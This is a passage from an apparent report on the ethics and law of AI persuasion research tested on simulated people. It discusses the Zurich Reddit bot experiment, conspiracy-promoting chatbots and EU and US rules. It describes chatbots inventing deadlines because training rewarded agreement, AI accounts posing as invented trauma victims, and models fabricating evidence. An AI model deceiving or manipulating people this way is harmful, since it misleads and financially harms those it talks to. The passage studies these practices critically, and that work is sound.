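Pressuring the target into agreement would still earn much more reward than it would lose. The program combines the rewards in a way that gives this part roughly three times the influence its raw points suggest, but that is not nearly enough to offset the gain. The simulated targets' instructions provide some protection by making many targets more resistant under pressure. Without that protection, the researchers would have to give the question much more weight. Even then, it would miss a lie that the target believed without feeling pressured, such as an invented figure for a fund's past returns.

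Leaving safeguards to later work is more defensible for a method that exists only on paper than for a trained model that others can use. Liu and colleagues describe their best version as the released model. A firm that can obtain it does not have to wait for the safer version.

#### Withholding what was built to persuade

Zhang and colleagues simulated the opinions of 851 Reddit users in 1,821 conversations. They had a language model rewrite the last message each user had received, then checked whether the simulated user's opinion changed. On average, adding arguments or replacing the message with a meme made the simulated users more favourable to the topic.

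Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether such simulations are too sensitive to context, and they state that they do not aim to manipulate real people. They removed or anonymised user names and avoided examples that might identify anyone. In their ethics statement, they do not mention asking the users for consent.

They acknowledge that someone could reuse the method to write persuasive messages or to fabricate public opinion on a large scale. They respond by not releasing "any component optimized for persuasion beyond the auditing pipeline itself". It is unclear whether they built such a component and withheld it, or are promising not to build one.

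The published method already includes two parts that are useful for building a persuader: a model that rewrites messages and a simulated reader that reacts to them. A programmer could add a loop that keeps whichever version gets the best reaction. Withholding a finished persuader still helps because it stops people who would not do this work themselves. But Zhang and colleagues could hardly have withheld the rewriting model and the simulated reader without making their audit much harder to check.

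#### Advising against misuse

Dönmez and Falenska took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They had language models write replies and compared these with human replies that had changed the original poster's mind. Paid workers judged 100 pairs, and in 83 of them a majority thought the model's reply was more likely to succeed.

Dönmez and Falenska warn that developers could use the findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes. They advise against this and call for ways to detect and prevent manipulative uses. The advice is unlikely to deter a firm that stands to profit. However, their study explains why some arguments are convincing and does not train a model to persuade, so they have less to withhold. Publishing the findings may also help people notice models' tactics, such as opening with "I understand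 your perspective" before disagreeing.

### Where review boards and universities come in

The only board review reported in these ethics statements concerned real people, and NeurIPS makes the same distinction. It has a review board approve each randomised experiment it runs on its reviewing process, because the experiments involve human reviewers, but a team that submits a manipulative chatbot trained on simulated retirees does not need a board's approval.

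University guidance can make this division hard to notice. The University of Washington and Washington University in St. Louis approaches described earlier both focus on the data that go into a study. Neither would lead reviewers to single out a chatbot tuned on simulated retirees, regardless of what it had learned to say to them.

Individual board members might still want to see a manipulation study that has no human participants. Klitzman interviewed board leaders about social risks before chatbots could simulate participants, so his findings cannot show how board members would respond to such a study.

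## When the research moves to tests on people

Once a team tries its technique on real people, it has to recruit them, tell them what they are agreeing to, and deal with any false beliefs the technique gives them. Informing participants can conflict with the aims of a persuasion study, because people who know exactly how a chatbot will try to influence them may respond differently.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

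Researchers don't have to reveal everything in advance. Trott distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, and notes that participants don't need to hear the whole theory behind a study. If the pension team told volunteers they would discuss savings with a chatbot, but not which sales tactics the study was comparing, that would be incomplete disclosure. Telling them the chatbot was a human adviser would be deception.

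Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers withheld or misrepresented. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the arts faculty's guide to applying for ethics review, sets out fairly typical rules. Researchers who deceive participants must tell them so, and explain why, as soon as data collection ends. If they collected data covertly, for instance by filming people without warning, they also need written consent to use it.

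In persuasion research, admitting the deception may not be enough. A volunteer who believes an invented figure for a fund's past returns also needs to hear that the figure is false.

### The exemption for benign interventions

Of the Common Rule's exemptions, the most relevant to persuasion is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), which covers "benign behavioral interventions". According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), it is for research where review would add little protection, because the risk is low and participants agree beforehand. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3* (2023) and the text of the rule published by USAMRDC, the US Army's medical research command, give these conditions:

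- The participants are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection.
- The researchers collect only spoken or written responses, or recordings.
- The data don't identify anyone, or disclosing the responses would not harm participants, or a board makes a limited check of how the researchers protect privacy.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and is unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect.
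- The researchers have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

The exemption does not cover research that deceives participants about "the nature or purposes of the research" unless they agree beforehand to being unaware or misled. The Social Security Administration's version of the rule has the same condition. UC Santa Barbara reproduces an example in which researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies. The study qualifies because the customers know that it involves deception and that they will learn the rest at the end.

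A trial in which volunteers discussed an imaginary €40,000 with the pension chatbot might also qualify. A trial that let them move their real savings probably would not, because a bad decision could harm them.

The conditions are hard to apply to a persuader model. A false claim about a fund is not obviously deception about the research, so the team could describe the study honestly and still let the chatbot make false claims about funds. The exemption would then depend on whether those claims were harmless. The condition about offence also depends on what the researchers have reason to think, and researchers who have never read their chatbot's transcripts may have no reason to think either that participants would be offended or that they wouldn't.

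### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested language models on ChangeMyView (r/changemyview), the Reddit forum that Dönmez and Falenska also studied. If a reply changes a user's view, the user can award it a "delta", so the forum has its own measure of persuasion. The researchers described their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each suitable post, the system took four steps:

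1. It assigned the post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on past replies that had won deltas.
2. It wrote 16 candidate replies.
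3. A language model judged the candidates against each other in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers state that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

The forum's users therefore saw replies that a model had picked as the best of 16, much as a charity might pick a subject line by testing it on simulated donors.

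The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them, after discarding those that had since been deleted. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The personalised and generic results are too close to tell apart, so profiling people may not have made the replies more persuasive.

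#### Invented people

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions the researchers planned to give the models. The instructions prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the models to invent a persona with past experiences. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One described the immigration history and voting habits of a wife's family that did not exist.

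The researchers gave the profiling model false information too. They wrote in its prompt that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt.

Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The other 13 posted most or all of the roughly 1,700 comments that the moderators counted. In their abstract, the researchers point out that users never raised concerns about AI and suggest that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities, but they do not mention the shadow-banned accounts.

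#### What the ethics committee advised

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers applied for ethics review in April 2024. The Reddit experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The faculty's ethics committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

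The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it. They later acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify this. In their abstract, they state that the committee approved the study, but do not mention the advice or the broken rule.

The forum's moderators also accused the researchers of changing the method after the review. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault Victims* quotes them as saying that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. Under the faculty's 2025 guide, researchers with approval for a group of studies need to reapply only if a change turns a "no" on their ethics checklist into a "yes", and they check this themselves. The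 guide is newer than the experiment, so the earlier rule may have been different.

#### The complaint and its aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting their data. The moderators told the forum about the study on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission if asked. They had already complained to the university, requested an apology and asked that the results not be published.

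In its first response, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university said the project yielded important insights and posed minimal risks, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

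Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data.

The university promised a detailed investigation. It also said the committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The September 2025 guide does not mention platforms or their communities, although applicants also complete a separate checklist. The outcomes of the investigation and of Reddit's legal demands are unclear.

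### Was a less intrusive design available?

The moderators argued that OpenAI had already shown a more ethical way to do this research. It had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without replying to anyone there. Dönmez and Falenska had paid workers compare human and AI replies, so their study didn't involve interacting with the forum's users either. But such judges can only estimate whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

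The Zurich researchers replied that earlier studies were too artificial and often paid their participants. They argued that an experiment with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". Consent does limit such experiments, since people who know they are talking to a chatbot may be more guarded or more trusting.

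However, r/changemyview was an odd place to study people who are unaware of persuasion, because its users ask others to challenge their views. The researchers cited this in defending their choice of forum. But the users did not know they were arguing with an AI posing as a person with an invented life story.

The fabrications also make the result harder to interpret. Willison suggests that debaters, human or machine, may do better if they can make up personal experiences than if they stick to the truth. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, criticises the lack of controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts. Deletions removed more than half of the posts, and the rest may not be typical.

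With the moderators' permission, the researchers could have asked forum users to join a study lasting several months. Users would have agreed to receive replies that might come from AI and might contain false personal details, without knowing which ones did, and the researchers would have told them everything at the end. People who signed up might have been more suspicious than usual, but they would still have been arguing about their own opinions on a familiar forum. The moderators were therefore right that less intrusive designs existed, although OpenAI's design would not have answered the researchers' question.

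In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says what she would check before letting researchers skip consent. The study should carry only everyday risks, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth it. Researchers should also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission too, just as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils.

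Hurst thinks the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk. But she admits that, as a committee member, she might not have predicted it.

### Would simulation have been more ethical?

The researchers could have tried their replies on simulated Reddit users, as Zhang and colleagues did. This would have been better for the people on the forum. None of them would have argued with an invented rape victim, and they would have had less reason to wonder whether they were talking to bots.

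The researchers wanted to know how unsuspecting people respond. A test on simulated users would not have answered that question, because it could only have predicted how people would respond.

If the study had used simulated participants, the risk of later misuse would have been about the same. A propagandist could copy a system that profiles people, drafts replies and picks the best one, however it was tested. But with no human participants, the study might never have gone to an ethics committee. In the real case, the committee recognised two of the main problems in advance, the lack of information for participants and the platform's rules, but it could not enforce its advice.

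Simulation would therefore have removed one risk but left another unreviewed. It would have been most useful as a first step, because the researchers could have read a few hundred simulated conversations, noticed the AI posing as a trauma counsellor, and changed its instructions before a real person saw a reply.

### Misleading volunteers and then correcting them

Researchers can study harmful persuasion with people's consent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for one side, chosen at random, and the participant rated their belief again. In three of the four studies, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent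 evidence.

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
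| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them. When it was instructed to raise belief, belief fell by 14 points.

Every participant whose chatbot had argued for a theory then went through a two-stage correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new chatbot that had been given the whole earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second. In the study with the safeguards removed, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

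Costello and colleagues also considered people outside the study. They wanted to know whether participants would spread the theories but did not want to cause anyone to post them online, so they asked for mock social media posts.

This treats participants much better than the Zurich experiment did, but it has limits. Participants gave their last rating immediately after the correction, so the results do not show whether its effect lasted. The pro-conspiracy conversations also increased trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories, and a correction aimed at specific false claims may not have reversed those effects.

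MIT's ethics committee found the research exempt. The paper does not name the category, but the benign-intervention exemption is plausible because the participants were adults who agreed in advance and typically talked to the first chatbot for five to ten minutes. If that exemption was used, calling the study harmless would have depended heavily on the correction working.

### What a board could ask about a technique tuned in simulation

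A technique that arrives from simulation already has a history, and a board would need to know about it to judge the risks to volunteers. For a persuader model like the pension chatbot, a board could ask:

1. **What did the training reward?** If it rewarded only agreement, the chatbot may have learned to lie.
2. **Who has read the transcripts?** The board could ask for a random sample as well as the conversations in which simulated retirees changed their minds most. These may reveal false deadlines or invented personas that the study plan does not mention.
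3. **Which weaknesses did the simulated participants lack?** Real retirees may be less numerate and easier to rush.
4. **Does the study need the chatbot to be able to lie?** Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. A study of honest persuasion could use a similar instruction.
5. **Will the chatbot change during the trial?** The team could keep one version throughout, or agree in advance which changes require a new review.
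6. **How will the team correct false beliefs?** It needs a record of what the chatbot told each volunteer, a way to reach people who leave early, and preferably a check some weeks later.
7. **Whose permission does the team need besides the volunteers'?** On a forum, this would include the moderators.
8. **What will happen to the chatbot afterwards?** The long-range-effects clause does not stop a US board from asking.

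The order of the questions matters if the team applies for an exemption. Whoever decides whether the trial is benign would need the answers to the first two beforehand, because a description such as "a ten-minute chat about savings" fits both an honest chatbot and a dishonest one.

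## Rules for companies, advertisers and political campaigns

A company that tests a chatbot on its own customers seldom has to submit the study to a review board. The Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded research, so it usually does not cover a firm that pays for its own. There are exceptions. For example, firms need a board's approval to test new drugs and many medical devices on people, and Maryland extends the federal rules to all research on human subjects in the state.

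### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in their news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions can spread between friends through online posts, without contact in person. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another, and hid posts at random from two control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words.

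The effect was tiny, but the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts.

Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two authors were at Cornell University when the experiment took place. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, a 2014 post on the blog The Laboratorium, collects the conflicting explanations of why Cornell's review board did not review it. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock saw only results, never user data, so the board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research". But the authors had told Susan Fiske, the editor who handled the paper, that the board approved the study as work on a pre-existing dataset, because Facebook filters people's feeds all the time anyway.

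The paper lists all three authors as designing the research, but Cornell said its researchers took part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped to write the paper. If they did help to design the experiment, they started work before the data existed. Even so, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study, according to VentureBeat.

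The journal PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

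The pension team could divide its work in the same way. It would tune the chatbot on simulated retirees, which involves no human subjects. The fund seller would then test the chatbot on its customers at its own expense and send the team a table of results. By Cornell's reasoning, the team would not be engaged in human research at either stage, so it could publish a paper about thousands of real customers without any board reviewing the work.

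### Simulated consumers and voters

Market researchers already offer to replace some customers with AI models. *IA's Code In Action*, an article from the Insights Association, the American trade body for market research, describes growing curiosity and debate about "synthetic participants", which it considers experimental. Baidu has used simulated customers to develop an insurance seller.

Political campaigns have begun to consider the method too. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast published in August before the American midterm elections, discusses focus groups of simulated voters. It is unclear how many campaigns use them, since campaigns have little reason to publish their research.

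Simulated voters appeal to campaigns because they provide answers quickly. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The output, ready within minutes, identifies the arguments that worked and the message to use next. Porter objects that the answer sounds reasonable although no voter gave it. He cites a comparison with a long-running American election survey, in which 48% of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of those, or about 15% of all the relationships, ran in the opposite direction, so a campaign that relied on one of them would court the wrong voters.

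Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas how his team would decide when a party may use simulated focus groups. A party should not use them to learn how people make sense of politics, because a model cannot reproduce an embarrassed silence or the person whose opinion changes everyone else's. It may use them to test a message or a position, depending on two further questions:

- **How risky is the decision?** Internal brainstorming is fine, but a party should not decide whether to join an alliance this way.
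- **How closely does the simulation match real voters?** Asking a chatbot to invent a voter is the weakest method. Digital twins may be more accurate, but they raise the most legal problems. Novelli prefers simulated populations that match the statistics of the electorate without copying anyone in it.

These rules protect the party from acting on bad evidence, but they would let a campaign test a misleading message as long as it could withdraw the message later. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a wider concern with Karpas. Politicians help shape what people talk about, so if they repeat a model's picture of public opinion to the public, the model's errors could become part of real opinion.

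### What industry codes require

In an article, Scott Swigart, a member of the Insights Association's standards committee, applies the association's code of ethics to simulated participants. His advice deals mostly with the people whose data go into a simulation. The code requires researchers to get consent before using someone's data in a way that differs materially from what the person agreed to. Swigart thinks making a synthetic copy of a respondent is probably such a use.

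Swigart doubts that most respondents know enough about synthetic participants to give informed consent, but the minimum he recommends is telling them only that future studies may use their data. A retiree who read such a notice would be unlikely to guess that a chatbot might practise selling to a simulation of her. Swigart also advises researchers to anonymise data before giving them to a model.

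The code protects clients by requiring sound methods and honest reporting. Researchers should disclose that participants are synthetic, explain the method's limitations, and say if they don't fully know what those limitations are.

If the fund seller hired a research agency to rank 100 sales messages by testing them on simulated retirees, the agency would have to tell the seller that the retirees were not real, but it would not have to tell the seller's customers anything. Under the code, researchers are to make sure that research subjects are not harmed "as a result of their participation in research", and a customer who receives the top-ranked message has not participated.

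The requirement to behave ethically and avoid damaging public confidence in research comes closest to a duty towards customers. An agency could cite it when refusing to help a client find the most convincing lie. But the requirement is meant to protect the reputation of research, and customers who never learn how a firm chose its message are unlikely to blame researchers for it.

ESOMAR, the international association for market research, publishes a code with the International Chamber of Commerce that has a similar structure. Researchers must avoid harming the people whose data they use, be open with clients about their methods, and keep research separate from selling. An agency therefore could not interview retirees about their savings and pass their names to the fund seller's sales team. But it could pass on the message that worked best on simulations of those retirees, because the message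 identifies nobody. ESOMAR has also published a list of questions for buyers of AI research services, which again mainly helps clients.

Advertising codes protect the people who see the ads. The International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code requires marketing to be honest and truthful, regardless of how the advertiser tested it. These codes often don't cover political messages. In Britain, for example, the advertising regulator does not handle complaints about ads whose main purpose is to influence voters.

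### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

The companies that make language models have their own rules for dangerous capabilities. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and set risk levels from low to critical for each.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion probably fits the last condition least well, because it tends to work gradually and people can change their minds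 back. However, an election result or the sale of a pension is harder to reverse.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed out that the old framework's critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

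The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to be the latest. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. Both events that prompted the decision involved hacking, so the new version will not necessarily bring persuasion back. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to its new model.

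Manipulation reappears in a different OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, because the company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

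The framework also covers harm on a very large scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In the earlier calculation, the pension chatbot cost one firm's customers €625,000. About 1,600 firms would have to cause the same loss to reach a billion euros, and that probably would not count as one incident.

Monitoring could still catch some misuse before customers are involved. If the pension team used an OpenAI model to play the retirees, the conversations would pass through OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could notice that someone was practising a fraud. OpenAI could not see the conversations if the team ran a model on its own computers.

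### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, sets a threshold that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people (Google DeepMind, 2026). This must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

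Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it. Under the company's framework, this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Security measures against theft of the model apply earlier. Google's researchers could therefore train a highly manipulative model on simulated people without first adding safeguards against misuse, provided they kept it secure and inside the company.

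The company's evidence about manipulation comes from real people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's decisions about imaginary investments and dietary supplements, among other things. They measured how often a model tried manipulative tactics and how often it succeeded. The models succeeded least on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

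That finding would help anyone judging the pension chatbot, because a test showing that it could not persuade people to buy vitamins would be weak evidence about whether it could persuade them to buy a fund. King also cautions that the studies took place in a controlled setting and may not predict what happens outside it.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

OpenAI's second document exists partly because of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. The chapter describes such manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort what people believe or do, either on a large scale or among important decision-makers. It particularly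 mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The description fits a persuader model well, but the safety chapter would probably not apply to the pension team. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training effort multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, and then by six. For a model as small as PROBE-RPO, with four billion parameters, and a generous 36 trillion fragments, the result is

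6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²³,

which is less than a tenth of the threshold. Tuning it to persuade retirees would add comparatively little.

The code and the two companies' frameworks concern what a developer's own models can do. None of them sets rules for outsiders who develop influence techniques on simulated people. The code includes simulations among the methods for evaluating a model, so a developer might use simulated people to test how manipulative its model is.

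### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act applies more directly to the fund seller. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a case only if it meets all five elements. The table applies these elements to two versions of the chatbot, one that invents deadlines and one that explains fees accurately.

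| Element of the ban | Invents deadlines | Explains fees |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Yes, if nobody has to intend the deception | No |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably | No |
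| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, for some customers | Possibly |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on the losses | Depends on the losses |

The word "purposefully" makes the second element difficult. Nobody told the pension chatbot to lie. It learned to invent deadlines because simulated retirees agreed more often when it did, and the firm may never have read the transcripts. The firm could argue that deception is purposeful only if a person intended it.

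The European Commission rejects that argument in its 2025 guidelines on the ban. Under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, for example when a model learns manipulative techniques because they earn good feedback in training. The Commission is more lenient towards a developer who took suitable precautions. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could still read the word more narrowly, but the third element supports the Commission's reading because it covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

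A regulator could establish the fourth element by comparing the chatbot with an ordinary sales message. If 1,250 more customers moved their savings after talking to the chatbot than after reading the message, some of them took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The regulator would not have to identify those customers, since the ban protects groups as well as individuals.

The least settled question is whether the harm is significant. The Act's preamble includes harm to financial interests, and the factors in the guidelines include how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. In the earlier calculation, 125 customers lost €5,000 each, which is an eighth of the savings of someone with €40,000. The ban might not apply if the fund suited most customers, even though the chatbot had lied to all of them.

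Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It would apply if the chatbot had learned to take advantage of customers who were confused because of their age, but not merely because it sold to retired people.

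The firm might escape both bans if it used simulation only to choose a message. Suppose it tested 100 emails on simulated retirees and an employee sent the highest-scoring one, which contained a false deadline. An AI system chose the email, but a person wrote and sent it, so it is debatable whether the system itself used a deceptive technique on anyone.

### The Act's exemptions for research

Two exemptions cover most of what happens before deployment. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, whoever does it. A company that tunes a sales chatbot on simulated customers can therefore use the second exemption despite its commercial purpose.

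The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines roughly as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. It would not cover a trial in which the firm offered real funds to 500 customers, but it would probably still cover a session in which volunteers discuss an imaginary €40,000. A university might still claim the first exemption for a real-world trial if it had built the chatbot only for research.

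Releasing the chatbot is a harder case, because once anyone can download it, research is no longer clearly its only purpose. However, the Act treats a system as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a chatbot for other researchers may not be doing that, even if firms also download it, so it could release the chatbot without clearly breaking the ban. The fund seller would be responsible as soon as it used the chatbot on customers, despite the open licence.

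Some members of the public would encounter the technique before anyone could enforce the ban. The exemptions are still well justified, because the ban is meant to prevent harm to people, and nothing the chatbot says to a simulated retiree can cost a person money. Researchers also need to build manipulative systems to learn how to detect them, which they could not do if the ban applied in the laboratory.

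### Consumer protection law

Consumer law regulates the seller's message, largely regardless of how the seller produced it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The false deadline would meet this test whether a chatbot or a salesman invented it, and whether or not the customer lost money.

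A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commission has said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This answers a question that the federal committee on research ethics left open about whether to consider risks to customers individually or together. Securities law separately prohibits false statements in the sale of investments, and states have their own consumer laws.

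EU consumer law is even more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to rush the consumer. A regulator could use this rule against the fund seller without proving significant harm or explaining how the chatbot worked.

Consumer law is less useful when the manipulation involves no false statement. A chatbot could detect that a customer is lonely and prolong a friendly conversation until they agree, without saying anything untrue. An American regulator could argue that this is unfair, but the firm would reply that customers could end the conversation at any time.

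It also does little to protect voters, because it covers only commerce. A campaign that used simulated voters to find the most effective false claim about an opponent would not be selling anything, and American courts protect much false political speech. The EU's ban also applies outside commerce, but it would be hard to show that a changed vote caused significant harm. The AI Act classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings additional duties. That category excludes tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics and whose output voters do not see directly. A campaign would probably argue that this exclusion covers its simulated focus group.

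### When each rule first applies to the pension chatbot

The table assumes that the university team releases the chatbot and that the firm sells funds in both Europe and the United States.

| Rule | When it first applies | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Market research codes, if the team or firm hires an agency that follows them | When the agency uses respondents' data or reports results to a client | Respondents and clients |
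| Google DeepMind's threshold | Before Google releases a new frontier model of its own, so not to this chatbot | The public, from severe harm |
| OpenAI's monitoring | When someone uses an OpenAI model to build or run the chatbot | The public, if OpenAI notices misuse |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | At a real-world trial that no research exemption covers, otherwise when the firm uses the chatbot | People the chatbot influences |
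| Consumer protection law | When the firm makes claims to customers | Customers |

If the team tuned a chatbot on simulated retirees, using a model on its own computers, none of these rules would apply until the chatbot reached real people. After that, if published transcripts of the simulations showed the chatbot making up deadlines, the firm would find it hard to tell a regulator that it could not have known. If the team had kept no transcripts, the regulator and the customers would have much less evidence.

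## Proposals for overseeing research on simulated participants

The university team may already have published the pension chatbot by the time most deployment rules apply. Oversight could start earlier if dual-use rules covered persuasion or if review boards weighed risks to people who are not research subjects. Researchers have also proposed other checks. Those written specifically for simulations mostly aim to make the simulations accurate and fair to the people they represent. Proposals that address harm to outsiders mostly come from work on AI research or consumer data in general.

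### Reviewing more simulation studies

In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that research with language models needs a wider ethics review than boards now provide. Universities and other institutions would consider four questions:

1. Is simulation appropriate for this research question and this population?
2. What validation with human participants does the study need?
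3. How will the researchers report their findings without misrepresenting anyone?
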